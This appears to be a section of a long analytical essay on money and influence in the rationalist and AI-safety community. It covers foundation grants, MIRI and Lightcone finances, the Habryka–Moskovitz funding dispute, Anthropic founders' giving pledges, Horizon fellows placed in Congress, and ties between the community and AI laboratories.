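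A third group of advisers considered "fairness", the subject that AI ethics researchers accuse the field of neglecting. Its choices included $170,000 for a laboratory on responsible AI at Cornell. The fund had forecast $2–4 million each for the fairness and freedom groups, but the fairness group directed $1.8 million, about 5% of the total, and the freedom group $14 million. Tallinn may have trusted the fairness advisers less, or they may have liked fewer of the applicants.

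The announcement also includes money that Lightcone receives on behalf of several independent researchers and projects that have no charity of their own. Four such recommendations came to $1,197,000, nearly as much as the amount recommended for Lightcone itself. Counting every payment to Lightcone as its own income would therefore almost double the total.

### What MIRI and Lightcone live on

American charities publish a yearly tax return called Form 990. The SneerClub poster CinnasVerses has gone through several that rationalist organisations filed for 2024. SneerClub is a forum devoted to mocking rationalists, so the posts are only leads until somebody checks them against the returns. Many of the claims are easy to check because they refer to particular entries on the form.

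By this account, MIRI received $25 million in 2021 and has relied on it since. Other forum posts trace most of that to cryptocurrency, including $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin. In 2024 MIRI spent $6.5 million, took in $1.5 million and ended the year with about $16 million. At a loss of $5 million a year, that money would last a little over three years. But MIRI projected that it would spend about $8 million in 2026, and possibly more than $10 million, which would shorten that time unless donations rose.

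CinnasVerses also gives Yudkowsky's 2024 pay as $599,970, which may include one-off payments. If the figure is right and typical, he is not making a financial sacrifice by most people's standards, though by the LessWrong commenter's figure, a senior engineer at OpenAI earns about 50% more.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the community's main forum and campus, is poorer. *Our 2026 Fundraiser* asks for about $2 million, mostly for LessWrong and related projects, and shows $1,457,155 raised. Habryka had warned that he expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling the Lighthaven campus if it raised less than $1.4 million. Judging by that page alone, Lightcone exceeded that minimum by about $57,000. Few powerful elites have to ask their readers to cover running costs, although some influential magazines have done so for decades.

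In 2022, FTX's foundation discussed with CFAR how to buy the Berkeley hotel that became the Lighthaven campus. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX's estate later sued CFAR to recover money that the exchange had given or lent. CinnasVerses puts the claim at $4.9 million, and adds that CFAR and Lightcone blame an escrow company for losing another $1 million. The complaint shows only what the estate sought, so finding out how much it recovered would require the settlement or the court's judgment.

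Most of the purchase money came from Tallinn. According to the complaint, a company he owns lent $20 million, secured by the property, to cover the $16.5 million price and $3.5 million of repairs. CinnasVerses reports that CFAR's 2024 return lists $22.0 million of land, buildings and equipment and $20.8 million of secured debt, so debt offset all but about $1.2 million of the property's book value.

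CinnasVerses finds it odd that CFAR declared the campus while Lightcone talked about owning it. This may simply be because Lightcone was a project of CFAR at the time. But Habryka has said that one of Tallinn's companies owns all the equity in Lighthaven, which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary loan. The deed and the loan agreement would clear this up, but Lightcone depends heavily on Tallinn's goodwill in either case.

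### Habryka's account of the shut-out

The main evidence against the idea of a single favoured elite comes from a 2024 LessWrong discussion. Someone wrote that people couldn't trust Open Philanthropy to do a good job on AI safety. Habryka replied that the problem was much broader, and that Open Philanthropy might no longer want to fund any of the organisations he had historically been excited about.

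He said that MIRI, Lightcone and CFAR could not get money. He also named the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to independent researchers; SPARC and FABRIC, two education charities for gifted students; Epistea, which supports projects in Prague; and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He guessed that Redwood would be refused too if it applied, though he was quite unsure. He wrote that "the original geeks are being thoroughly ousted" and said that the people he credited with creating or shaping AI safety and rationalism could not get money either, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Daniel Kokotajlo.

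In his view, Open Philanthropy now wanted grantees who would never embarrass Moskovitz. It avoided people who said strange or controversial things, and it avoided policy work that was even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Nobody announced these rules, but groups that did not follow them got less money each year.

Habryka also described something like a blacklist, under which an organisation that did any substantial work in a forbidden area could lose funding for all its other work, however good. He said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed this to him.

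He made a number of corrections, some of them within hours:

- Open Philanthropy had recently funded two groups he thought good, FAR AI and AI Impacts.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and METR, which tests AI models, had mostly avoided the money themselves because of conflicts of interest.
- ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, could very likely get a grant, and so could the researcher Carl Shulman.
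- "Unable to get funding" meant unable to get it for the work that a person considered most important.

One reader thought it was misleading for Habryka's list to include the Oxford institute, which had received £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka replied that he meant Open Philanthropy as it had since become. The institute had closed by then, so nobody could test the claim. He agreed that Open Philanthropy had supported almost everyone on his list, directly or indirectly, in 2022.

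Since about 2023, many of the movement's founders probably could not have got Open Philanthropy's money for the work they most wanted to do. Habryka has a stake in the matter because his own organisation lost its funding, and much of his list consists of guesses about applications that nobody made. But he is better placed to guess than most people because he knew the funder's staff well. He also admitted that his predictions had sometimes been too optimistic. A few months earlier, he had given SPARC only a 50% chance of losing its grant, and it then lost it.

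### The replies

A researcher at an AI company called the claim about the founders "obviously false". The researcher wrote that many early AI-safety people no longer needed grants because they worked for AI companies or governments. Habryka said this hardly reassured him, since the companies' incentives were even worse than the funder's. But the researcher's point matters for the question of power, because somebody who leaves a small nonprofit for a senior job at Google DeepMind stops appearing in the grant records and probably gains influence.

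Another reader doubted that there was a real blacklist. Open Philanthropy listed only two people making grants for technical safety research, the reader argued, so it might have funded few rationalists because it funded few people overall. Habryka agreed that readers overestimated the size of this programme, which he put at about $50 million a year, but said Open Philanthropy was still by far the largest funder in the field when training and policy work were included.

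The sharpest criticism of Open Philanthropy came from a commenter who was fairly relaxed about rationalists losing their grants, but had seen the funder try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. Its staff apparently thought these people were too inexperienced and the risk of a bad impression was too high. The commenter thought this was poor judgment, but credited the staff with building up the field and starting the careers of several policy leaders, especially in Britain.

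If that account is right, it is better evidence of power than any grant total, because it describes a funder discouraging people from doing what they wanted to do. But it comes from one unnamed witness, who said that the worst of it had passed. In that account, a foundation's staff held the power and used it against people who shared the rationalists' fears.

### What the funder says

Good Ventures announced its withdrawals in June 2024. It said it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one area. It gave limited time and energy as the reason, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not the staff of Open Philanthropy.

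The figures are consistent with both Habryka's account and the foundation's, though the two sound like descriptions of different events. Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy, and 5% of that is $30 million. MIRI and Lightcone together need perhaps $10 million. A cut that is small relative to the foundation's giving could therefore remove the largest supporter of several rationalist organisations.

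*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a question on the EA Forum, notes that neither body published a list of what it would no longer fund. Readers pieced together a list that included building the rationalist community, the welfare of wild animals and insects, and the possible moral status of digital minds.

Moskovitz then answered critics at length on the EA Forum. He said that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, since controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence. He said he couldn't know everyone in the community, and had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust people by default. He had tried to cut funding selectively before settling for "broad strokes". He also disliked the rationalist habit of discussing offensive ideas out of context, and didn't want to fund it. He suggested that rationalists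 who wanted to decide freely how to use money should find a funder who believed in their approach.

This largely confirms Habryka's description of broad exclusions but disputes the motive. It also shows that access to a donor does not guarantee money. Habryka traded long comments with Moskovitz, one of the richest donors in the world. Moskovitz accepted his judgement that the cuts were making people at Open Philanthropy afraid to speak, and promised to try to reduce the effect. He also, in effect, allowed Habryka to message him privately about it, but Lightcone still got no grant.

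The claim about right-wing groups held up less well. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI and by then worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did avoid some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but nothing like everything "even slightly right of center". He said his team recommended such work to other donors and had looked for more of it for years, but lacked good proposals rather than money.

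Habryka thought Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so other donors were too small to matter. Muehlhauser said this was untrue. Later figures from Coefficient Giving allow a rough check. Other donors' money more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, while total giving rose by more than half to over $1 billion. This implies that other donors supplied roughly $100 million of $670 million in 2024, or 15%. Habryka's figure therefore looks too high as a simple share of the money, though he meant to exclude grants that other donors would have made anyway. Even at 85%, one couple's preferences would determine where most of the money went.

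Muehlhauser's career is a reason for caution in this dispute, because MIRI could be unable to get a grant while he, one of its former directors, helped decide who got one.

### The position since 2024

The exclusion has softened. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future. Redwood received its $36 million a month later, so Habryka's guess about Redwood does not hold for the funder today.

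In 2026 Lightcone launched a platform on which donors share applications and advisers and split the cost of grants they agree on. Surprisingly, Moskovitz tentatively agreed to put money through Habryka in this way. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) lists about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round, and $10 million over the first year if it went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. The first advisers include Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz and Habryka.

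These people can now advise Moskovitz, who had refused to fund their organisations, on which grants to make. He still controls his own money, as does every donor on the platform, and his $5 million is only about 0.5% of what Open Philanthropy expected to give to AI safety in 2026. But Habryka has become a gatekeeper himself, because he selects all the advisers except those whom donors bring. Advisers earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to please donors. However, nobody on the platform can veto another donor's grant.

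This is strong evidence against the idea that a single elite looks after its own members. The richest donor and the community's best-known organisations fell out over money, and the donor prevailed easily. The dispute is weaker evidence that the wider AI-safety field lacks power, because critics who count Open Philanthropy as part of the elite can accept all of Habryka's account and say that the rationalists lost an argument within that elite.

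### The money from Anthropic

Donations from Anthropic's seven founders may soon make all of these sums look small. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price in November's sale. Less than a month earlier, the same pledge was worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and its value could fall just as quickly.

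Anthropic's filing describes its founders' giving pledges as "voluntary, revocable" and leaves the amounts, dates and recipients undecided, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The company has made a firmer commitment by putting 846.8 million of its shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth roughly $74 billion a few days after the sale. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts at up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

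If the founders gave away a tenth of their pledge each year, they would give $11 billion a year, about twenty times what the funders in the table gave to AI safety in 2025. Much of it might go to work on malaria or farm animal welfare. Berger, whose organisation is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much it would receive.

The news site Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* makes educated guesses about who will get the money. Groups that test models or write practical safety rules are likely to be well funded, because their work makes Anthropic look responsible. MIRI and PauseAI, which want to halt or slow the companies, probably won't get much. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its own money from Open Philanthropy. If the guesses are right, the new donors would leave out some of the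 same groups that Open Philanthropy did, for a different reason.

Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but its staff could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Several other groups, including MIRI, have no published rule about gifts from AI companies' employees.

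Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) already treats this wealth as power, and predicts that the employees will probably "take matters into their own hands". That is premature as a description of grants, since most of the money hasn't been given away yet, but expecting money can change behaviour before it arrives. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says that the organisers of this new fund for AI projects are betting on a great deal of money arriving soon. A nonprofit with the same expectation might decide not to publish criticism of Anthropic, and grant databases wouldn't record that decision.

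### Why unequal success rates don't prove favouritism

A funder's records could show that applicants who knew its staff succeeded more than twice as often as strangers, even if the funder had not favoured them. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

| Hypothetical applications | From connected applicants | From unconnected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals | 30 of 60 funded (50%) | 10 of 20 funded (50%) |
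| Weak proposals | 4 of 40 funded (10%) | 18 of 180 funded (10%) |
| All proposals | 34 of 100 funded (34%) | 28 of 200 funded (14%) |

Here the funder treats equally good proposals the same. Connected applicants do better overall because more of their proposals are strong, perhaps because they have worked in the field longer.

A funder can also favor connected applicants even when both groups succeed at the same overall rate. Suppose 100 connected applicants submit 20 strong proposals and 80 weak ones, and the funder accepts 12 of the strong and 16 of the weak. Another 100 applicants, without connections, submit 60 strong proposals and 40 weak ones, and the funder accepts 24 of the strong and 4 of the weak. Each group wins 28 grants, but the acceptance rate for strong proposals is 60% with connections and 40% without, and for weak proposals it is 20% with connections and 10% without.

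Merit is harder to compare than the table makes it look. Connected people may write better proposals because a friend told them what the funder wanted, so a difference in merit may itself result from access. Reviewers may also give high scores to people who think as they do. If so, comparing applicants with equal scores would hide the bias that critics suspect. It would help to have strangers score the proposals without names and to check years later which projects had worked.

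Most grant applications are refused. Alexander, a blogger, funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6%, according to his *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced 60 grants for alignment research after receiving more than 800 applications, or about 7%. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a funder has blacklisted the applicant. Alexander also says that he turned down some good ideas because of "complicated conflicts of interest", so knowing the funder can prevent an applicant from getting a grant.

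Published lists of winners can't settle any of this. A proper test would need records that funders mostly keep private:

- every rejected application, with the sum requested and the date
- how each applicant reached the funder, including referrals and any invitation to apply
- who declared a conflict, and whether they left the discussion or only the vote
- each reviewer's scores before and after talking to the others
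- any grant that staff recommended and the donor then refused

Some of these records probably exist already. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's program stores its advisers' numerical judgements. On Lightcone Commons, staff rate each application from one to five stars before the advisers rank it. A researcher could check whether the advisers' friends receive more money than strangers whose applications had the same star rating. The platform's donors and advisers can see most of this material, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says that participants must be people the organisers trust to keep it confidential.

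The researcher would also need to know who never applied. Some people don't apply because they have heard that people like them don't get funded. Habryka's complaint was largely about this group, which would be missing even from a complete archive of rejections. Some proposals may also fail before the main advisers see them, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees full consideration in 2026 only to applicants who first win a small "speculation grant".

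## Positions: government fellows, laboratories and personal networks

Some of the grant money funds people who work in other organisations. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was covering the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. They were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit then about a year old. Critics still cite them as proof that the community has people inside government.

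### The Horizon fellows in 2023

Three senators led Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation when he was Senate majority leader: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), a column on Politico's findings. So did Richard Blumenthal, an influential member of the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

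A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay government fellows' salaries. Lazzaro describes the influence as covert, but Open Philanthropy advertised the programme on its website in 2021, and Open Philanthropy (2022) listed a grant of $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows. Still, few voters would have known who was paying their senator's aide.

The 2021 advertisement explains how the placements worked. Open Philanthropy wanted people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Those going to agencies and think tanks trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, then had two months to find a host. Staff coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, but the host decided whether to take them. Placements lasted six or twelve months, and fellows could renew them once. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows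 directly and others through a partner organisation.

The funder therefore had most of its influence before the fellows reached Washington. Senators could choose their fellows, but only from people a foundation worried about AI had already selected. This could tilt the advice Congress received even if nobody gave the fellows orders.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that their funder cared about. Other critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Lazzaro treats the whole operation as Silicon Valley pursuing its commercial interests, which is less convincing. Open Philanthropy's $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017 was a grant to a nonprofit and bought no shares. However, Moskovitz had himself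 invested in Anthropic, so the worry about money had some basis.

### Horizon's reply

Remco Zwetsloot, a co-founder of Horizon, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the programme independently from the start, Horizon took no positions on policy, and fellows and their hosts decided what the fellows worked on. Horizon would refuse money from donors who wanted particular policies in return. Some fellows had no connection to work on existential risk. One had helped to run the government's programme of free Covid-19 tests, and others worked on checking AI tools for unfairness or on technology infrastructure in Africa.

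The claim of independence is partly right. Open Philanthropy put its name on the first fellowship and ran it in-house, because Zwetsloot had no charity of his own to receive the money. He had worked at a Georgetown think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy, and had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. Horizon later became a separate organisation and looked for other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

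Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another 59% came from donor-advised funds, which hold money for donors and pass it on under the fund's own name. Open Philanthropy has given through such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which supplied $6.5 million of the grants to Horizon. The filings therefore don't show whether Moskovitz and Tuna's share was 39% or much more.

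Zwetsloot's other argument, that government lacks people who understand AI, is stronger. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, notes that fewer than 1% of people who finish a doctorate in AI go into government. Among other fellowships, one received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and another had 100 congressional offices competing for 30 fellows in 2019. These demand figures overstate the shortage somewhat, because an office will take a free employee it doesn't badly need.

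But the shortage has lasted. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* that, in October 2026, no House member seemed to have a personal aide working only on AI. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 reports before Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. It cost $22 million a year, and one expert quoted in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* estimates that a replacement would cost about $100 million today. In the same article, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who broadly approves of private fellowships, asks why Congress relies on them when it "can just hire it itself".

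### The fellows the companies paid for

In December, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, sent six fellows to the Senate to work on AI, five of whom had doctorates in the subject. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* cites a Politico report from the same month, which found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the funding. Google and OpenAI had never before paid for one of the AAAS's technology programmes.

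Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, proposed the idea to the association's chief executive over dinner in July, and within weeks the association decided to go ahead. Mundie said it was a purely personal initiative and that he had not discussed it with any company he worked for. The association said the companies had no say in whom it hired or where the fellows went.

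| | Horizon's first fellows | The science association's AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Open Philanthropy | Five technology companies (about 35%), with foundations and individuals giving the rest |
| Donors' stake | Beliefs about AI's dangers, and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | Direct commercial interest in the rules |
| Who chose the fellows | Open Philanthropy's programme | The association |
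| Defence | Hosts direct the work | Donors have no say in hiring or placement |

To his credit, Stretton objected to this scheme too, in nearly the same terms. If a salary buys loyalty, both schemes are a concern, but the companies have the plainer conflict of interest because a licensing law could cost them billions. Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. But a single funder dominated Horizon's first year, while the five companies together paid for only about a third of the association's scheme and wanted different things from Congress.

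The two camps also have ties to each other. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $150,000 to the science association and $240,000 to TechCongress, which runs a third fellowship. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces 15 congressional fellows for 2026.

These schemes all cost far less than lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy gave for its fellows that year. A dollar spent on a fellow may buy more influence, though, because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

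### How many there are now

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown a great deal. Its January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), reported more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and announced 35 more for the year, which makes about 115 in all. Elsewhere the advertisement gives the figure as "100+", perhaps because it counts some of the new fellows.

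Horizon doesn't seem to publish how many fellows are serving today. The 35 from this year's group should be serving, along with anyone from the year before who took a second term. Earlier groups averaged about 20, so a fair guess is between 35 and 60 fellows across Congress, the agencies and think tanks.

The alumni may matter more. According to Binghamton University's call for applicants, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90% of them moved into full-time policy or government jobs. If about 70 people have finished the fellowship, that is more than 60 people. Past fellows have worked at the Departments of Commerce and State, the military research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on China, and at think tanks including the Carnegie Endowment and the conservative Foundation for American Innovation. Alumni have also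 taken jobs at the Department of War. Some may still have been there when it attacked effective altruism in September 2026, which would suggest that junior posts carry limited influence.

Horizon's salaries for 2027 are at least $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. In 2026, Horizon also launched a faster programme to put experienced people into executive offices that deal with AI security. Senior fellows on that track start at $250,000, according to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. People on these grades could plausibly make decisions, or at least advise those who do, which was less true of many fellows in 2023.

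Including people who only attended Horizon's workshops could easily inflate the total. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists recent participants who now work at or have ties to the White House science office, the federal centre that tests AI models, and the American Enterprise Institute. Attending a workshop is a much weaker link to Horizon than receiving a year's salary from it, and some of these people were presumably heading for Washington anyway.

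### Whom does a fellow work for?

Horizon responds that the host supervises and directs everything a fellow does. That is also true of most congressional aides, yet people who have worked with them know that they shape what their bosses do. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation describes staff coming to him for help because "my boss wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing else. Such vague instructions give an aide a lot of room to decide what the boss will do.

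The best-documented case concerns Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While a Horizon fellow worked in his office, his staff and Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters together about chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on selling such chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and Banks's office did not reply.

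That silence is not enough evidence for the headline. Republican national-security hawks wanted tighter limits on chips for their own reasons, and Banks might well have introduced the same bill without the fellow. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out. So even if the fellow wrote all of it, the episode shows influence over one senator's proposal but not over American law.

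The newspaper has better evidence on what fellows believe. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another studying them at the Commerce Department. But a source close to Horizon said fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI. The newspaper counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones.

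A fellow can also act from conviction rather than loyalty to the funder. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and it recruits through ordinary university careers pages. It also advertises on the effective altruism movement's website, where *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists the job under "global catastrophic risks". Someone who applies after reading that page probably already worries about AI. That person might push for the same policies even if the Treasury paid their salary, in which case the funder's contribution was to get them to Washington.

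Researchers could test how much difference fellows make by comparing offices that got one with offices that wanted one but didn't. In 2019, 100 offices competed for 30 fellows, which left 70 offices as a natural comparison group. If offices with Horizon fellows later introduced many more bills about AI than offices that had tried to get one and failed, that would be good evidence of influence. The two groups would not be identical, since fellows prefer offices that already care about their subject, but the comparison would be better evidence than a list of where fellows worked. Nobody seems to have done this for Horizon.

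A fellow's placement in government also limits what they can do. Irwin explains that committee staff have most of the technical knowledge in Congress, and the party in power hires most of them. Members' personal aides adjust the committees' briefings to suit their bosses. A fellow who works for a minority-party senator, or for one on the wrong committee, may write excellent memos that have no effect on policy.

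### Ties to the laboratories

Rationalists had links to the leading AI companies long before they had fellows in Congress. Some of these links are friendships, investments or memberships, and others are only shared ideas. A critic who calls them all "ties" makes them sound like a single chain of command.

| Link | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name, and met Peter Thiel through it | Introduction | Thiel's venture fund became an early investor |
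| Legg told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century" | Shared ideas | He stayed at DeepMind and worked on building AGI |
| Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind | Investment by a member | It ended when Google bought the company in 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board | Grant with a board seat | Karnofsky left the board in 2021 |
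| Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela | Friendship and family | The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic |
| Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part | Investment by a member and an EA donor | Much larger investors followed |
| FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 | Investment by an EA donor | FTX's estate sold the shares in 2024 |

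The DeepMind introduction may be the most consequential of these, because few investors in 2010 would listen to somebody who wanted to build a thinking machine. The contacts helped start one of the first companies aiming to build a superhuman machine, which MIRI didn't want. Yudkowsky was trying to make sure that nobody built one before people knew how to control it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people in the field interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling him. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky had enormous influence but very little control, and it seems unlikely that anyone would seek that kind of power.

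Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI bought something closer to control. OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million, so the $30 million was nearly a quarter of them, and Karnofsky got a vote on the board. The funder disclosed the shared house and the engagement when it announced the grant, which was the honest thing to do. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and a stranger with a competing laboratory could not have talked to the grant-maker over breakfast. The money's importance faded fast once Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. (The next section deals with the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023.)

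Anthropic has the densest set of links. Dario Amodei runs it, Daniela Amodei is its president, and Karnofsky, by then her husband, joined the staff in 2025. Two of the three had been discussing AI's dangers with rationalists since 2013 or earlier. It is harder to say who is a member. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", which critics took as evasion. It might have been, but people do drift away from movements, and being married to an effective altruist does not make someone a member.

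Anthropic also gave outsiders formal control through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no shares in the company who gained the right to choose a majority of its directors. In 2023, Anthropic named the first five trustees, including Christiano, Jason Matheny of the think tank RAND, and Zach Robinson, who was then running an effective altruist organisation. Hardly anyone in the AI-safety field has held a position with more formal power.

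The trustees' first two choices of director were Jay Kreps, who runs a data company, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. Neither came from the community, so a researcher who looked only at the list of trustees would have predicted a different board. Perhaps the trustees thought that experienced businesspeople would serve the company's mission best, or perhaps they had less freedom in practice than the documents gave them.

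### Do they change the laboratory, or does it change them?

People who worry about AI often join AI companies hoping to make them more careful. Two episodes at OpenAI suggest when this works.

In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training machines with human ratings instead of a hand-written score. They saw it as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used a version to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and the rest of the industry copied it. Alignment researchers thus changed the main product of every large laboratory, but they probably also sped up the AI race that many of them feared, because their method made chatbots pleasant to use.

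The other episode began in July 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team that would work out how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, even though its researchers had good titles, a public promise and a direct line to the chief executive.

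The researchers got their way when their idea improved the product and failed when they needed resources that the product also needed. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these are consistent with safety staff having influence mainly where their interests match the company's.

It is harder to find out whether the companies change the people who work there, because those who stay are not a random sample of those who joined. Suppose a laboratory hires 100 safety researchers, of whom 50 trust its leaders and 50 doubt them. Over three years, 10 of the trusting and 35 of the doubters resign. That leaves 40 who trust the leaders and 15 who don't, so the share who trust them has risen from 50% to 73% although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider comparing the staff before and after would probably conclude that the company had persuaded them.

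Separating the two effects would require asking the same people what they believed before they joined and again several years later, including those who had left. In *What just happened?*, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher thinks that ambition did distort people's reasoning, including the researcher's own. Zwetsloot, by contrast, said that some former employees of AI companies he has met are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there. Both effects surely occur, but nobody has good figures on which is more common, so for now a congressional fellow's past job at OpenAI is poor evidence of what the fellow thinks about the company.

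### An ethnography of the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to explain how these people came to think alike. Its main idea, "epistemic culture", comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who used the term for the habits by which a group of specialists produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues trace the origins of effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety, and argue that the communities around these ideas have merged into one that sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge at the same time.

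They examine four places where this happens: online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

Forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prizes could each give a small group influence. A student reads on a forum that AI is the most important problem in the world, and a careers adviser then suggests jobs that would help to solve it. A forecast turns a vague fear into a date or percentage that a journalist can print. Research papers give officials something to cite, and prizes attract clever people to questions that interest the sponsor.

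A 2022 contest illustrates the last of these. FTX's foundation offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would move its estimates of AI's dangers far enough in either direction. This was an unusually generous invitation to critics, but entrants had to argue about the size of a probability. Someone who thought that such probabilities were meaningless, or that biased software mattered more, had little to gain by entering. The contest fits Rao's complaint that rationalists doubt their numbers more readily than their framework.

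Ahmed attributes the culture's influence to the spread of its members through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. According to a summary published by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, this dispersal "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI". "Ensures" is too strong. Having people in many places gives a group many chances to speak, but Leike's team at OpenAI had plenty of input and still did not get the computing power it wanted.

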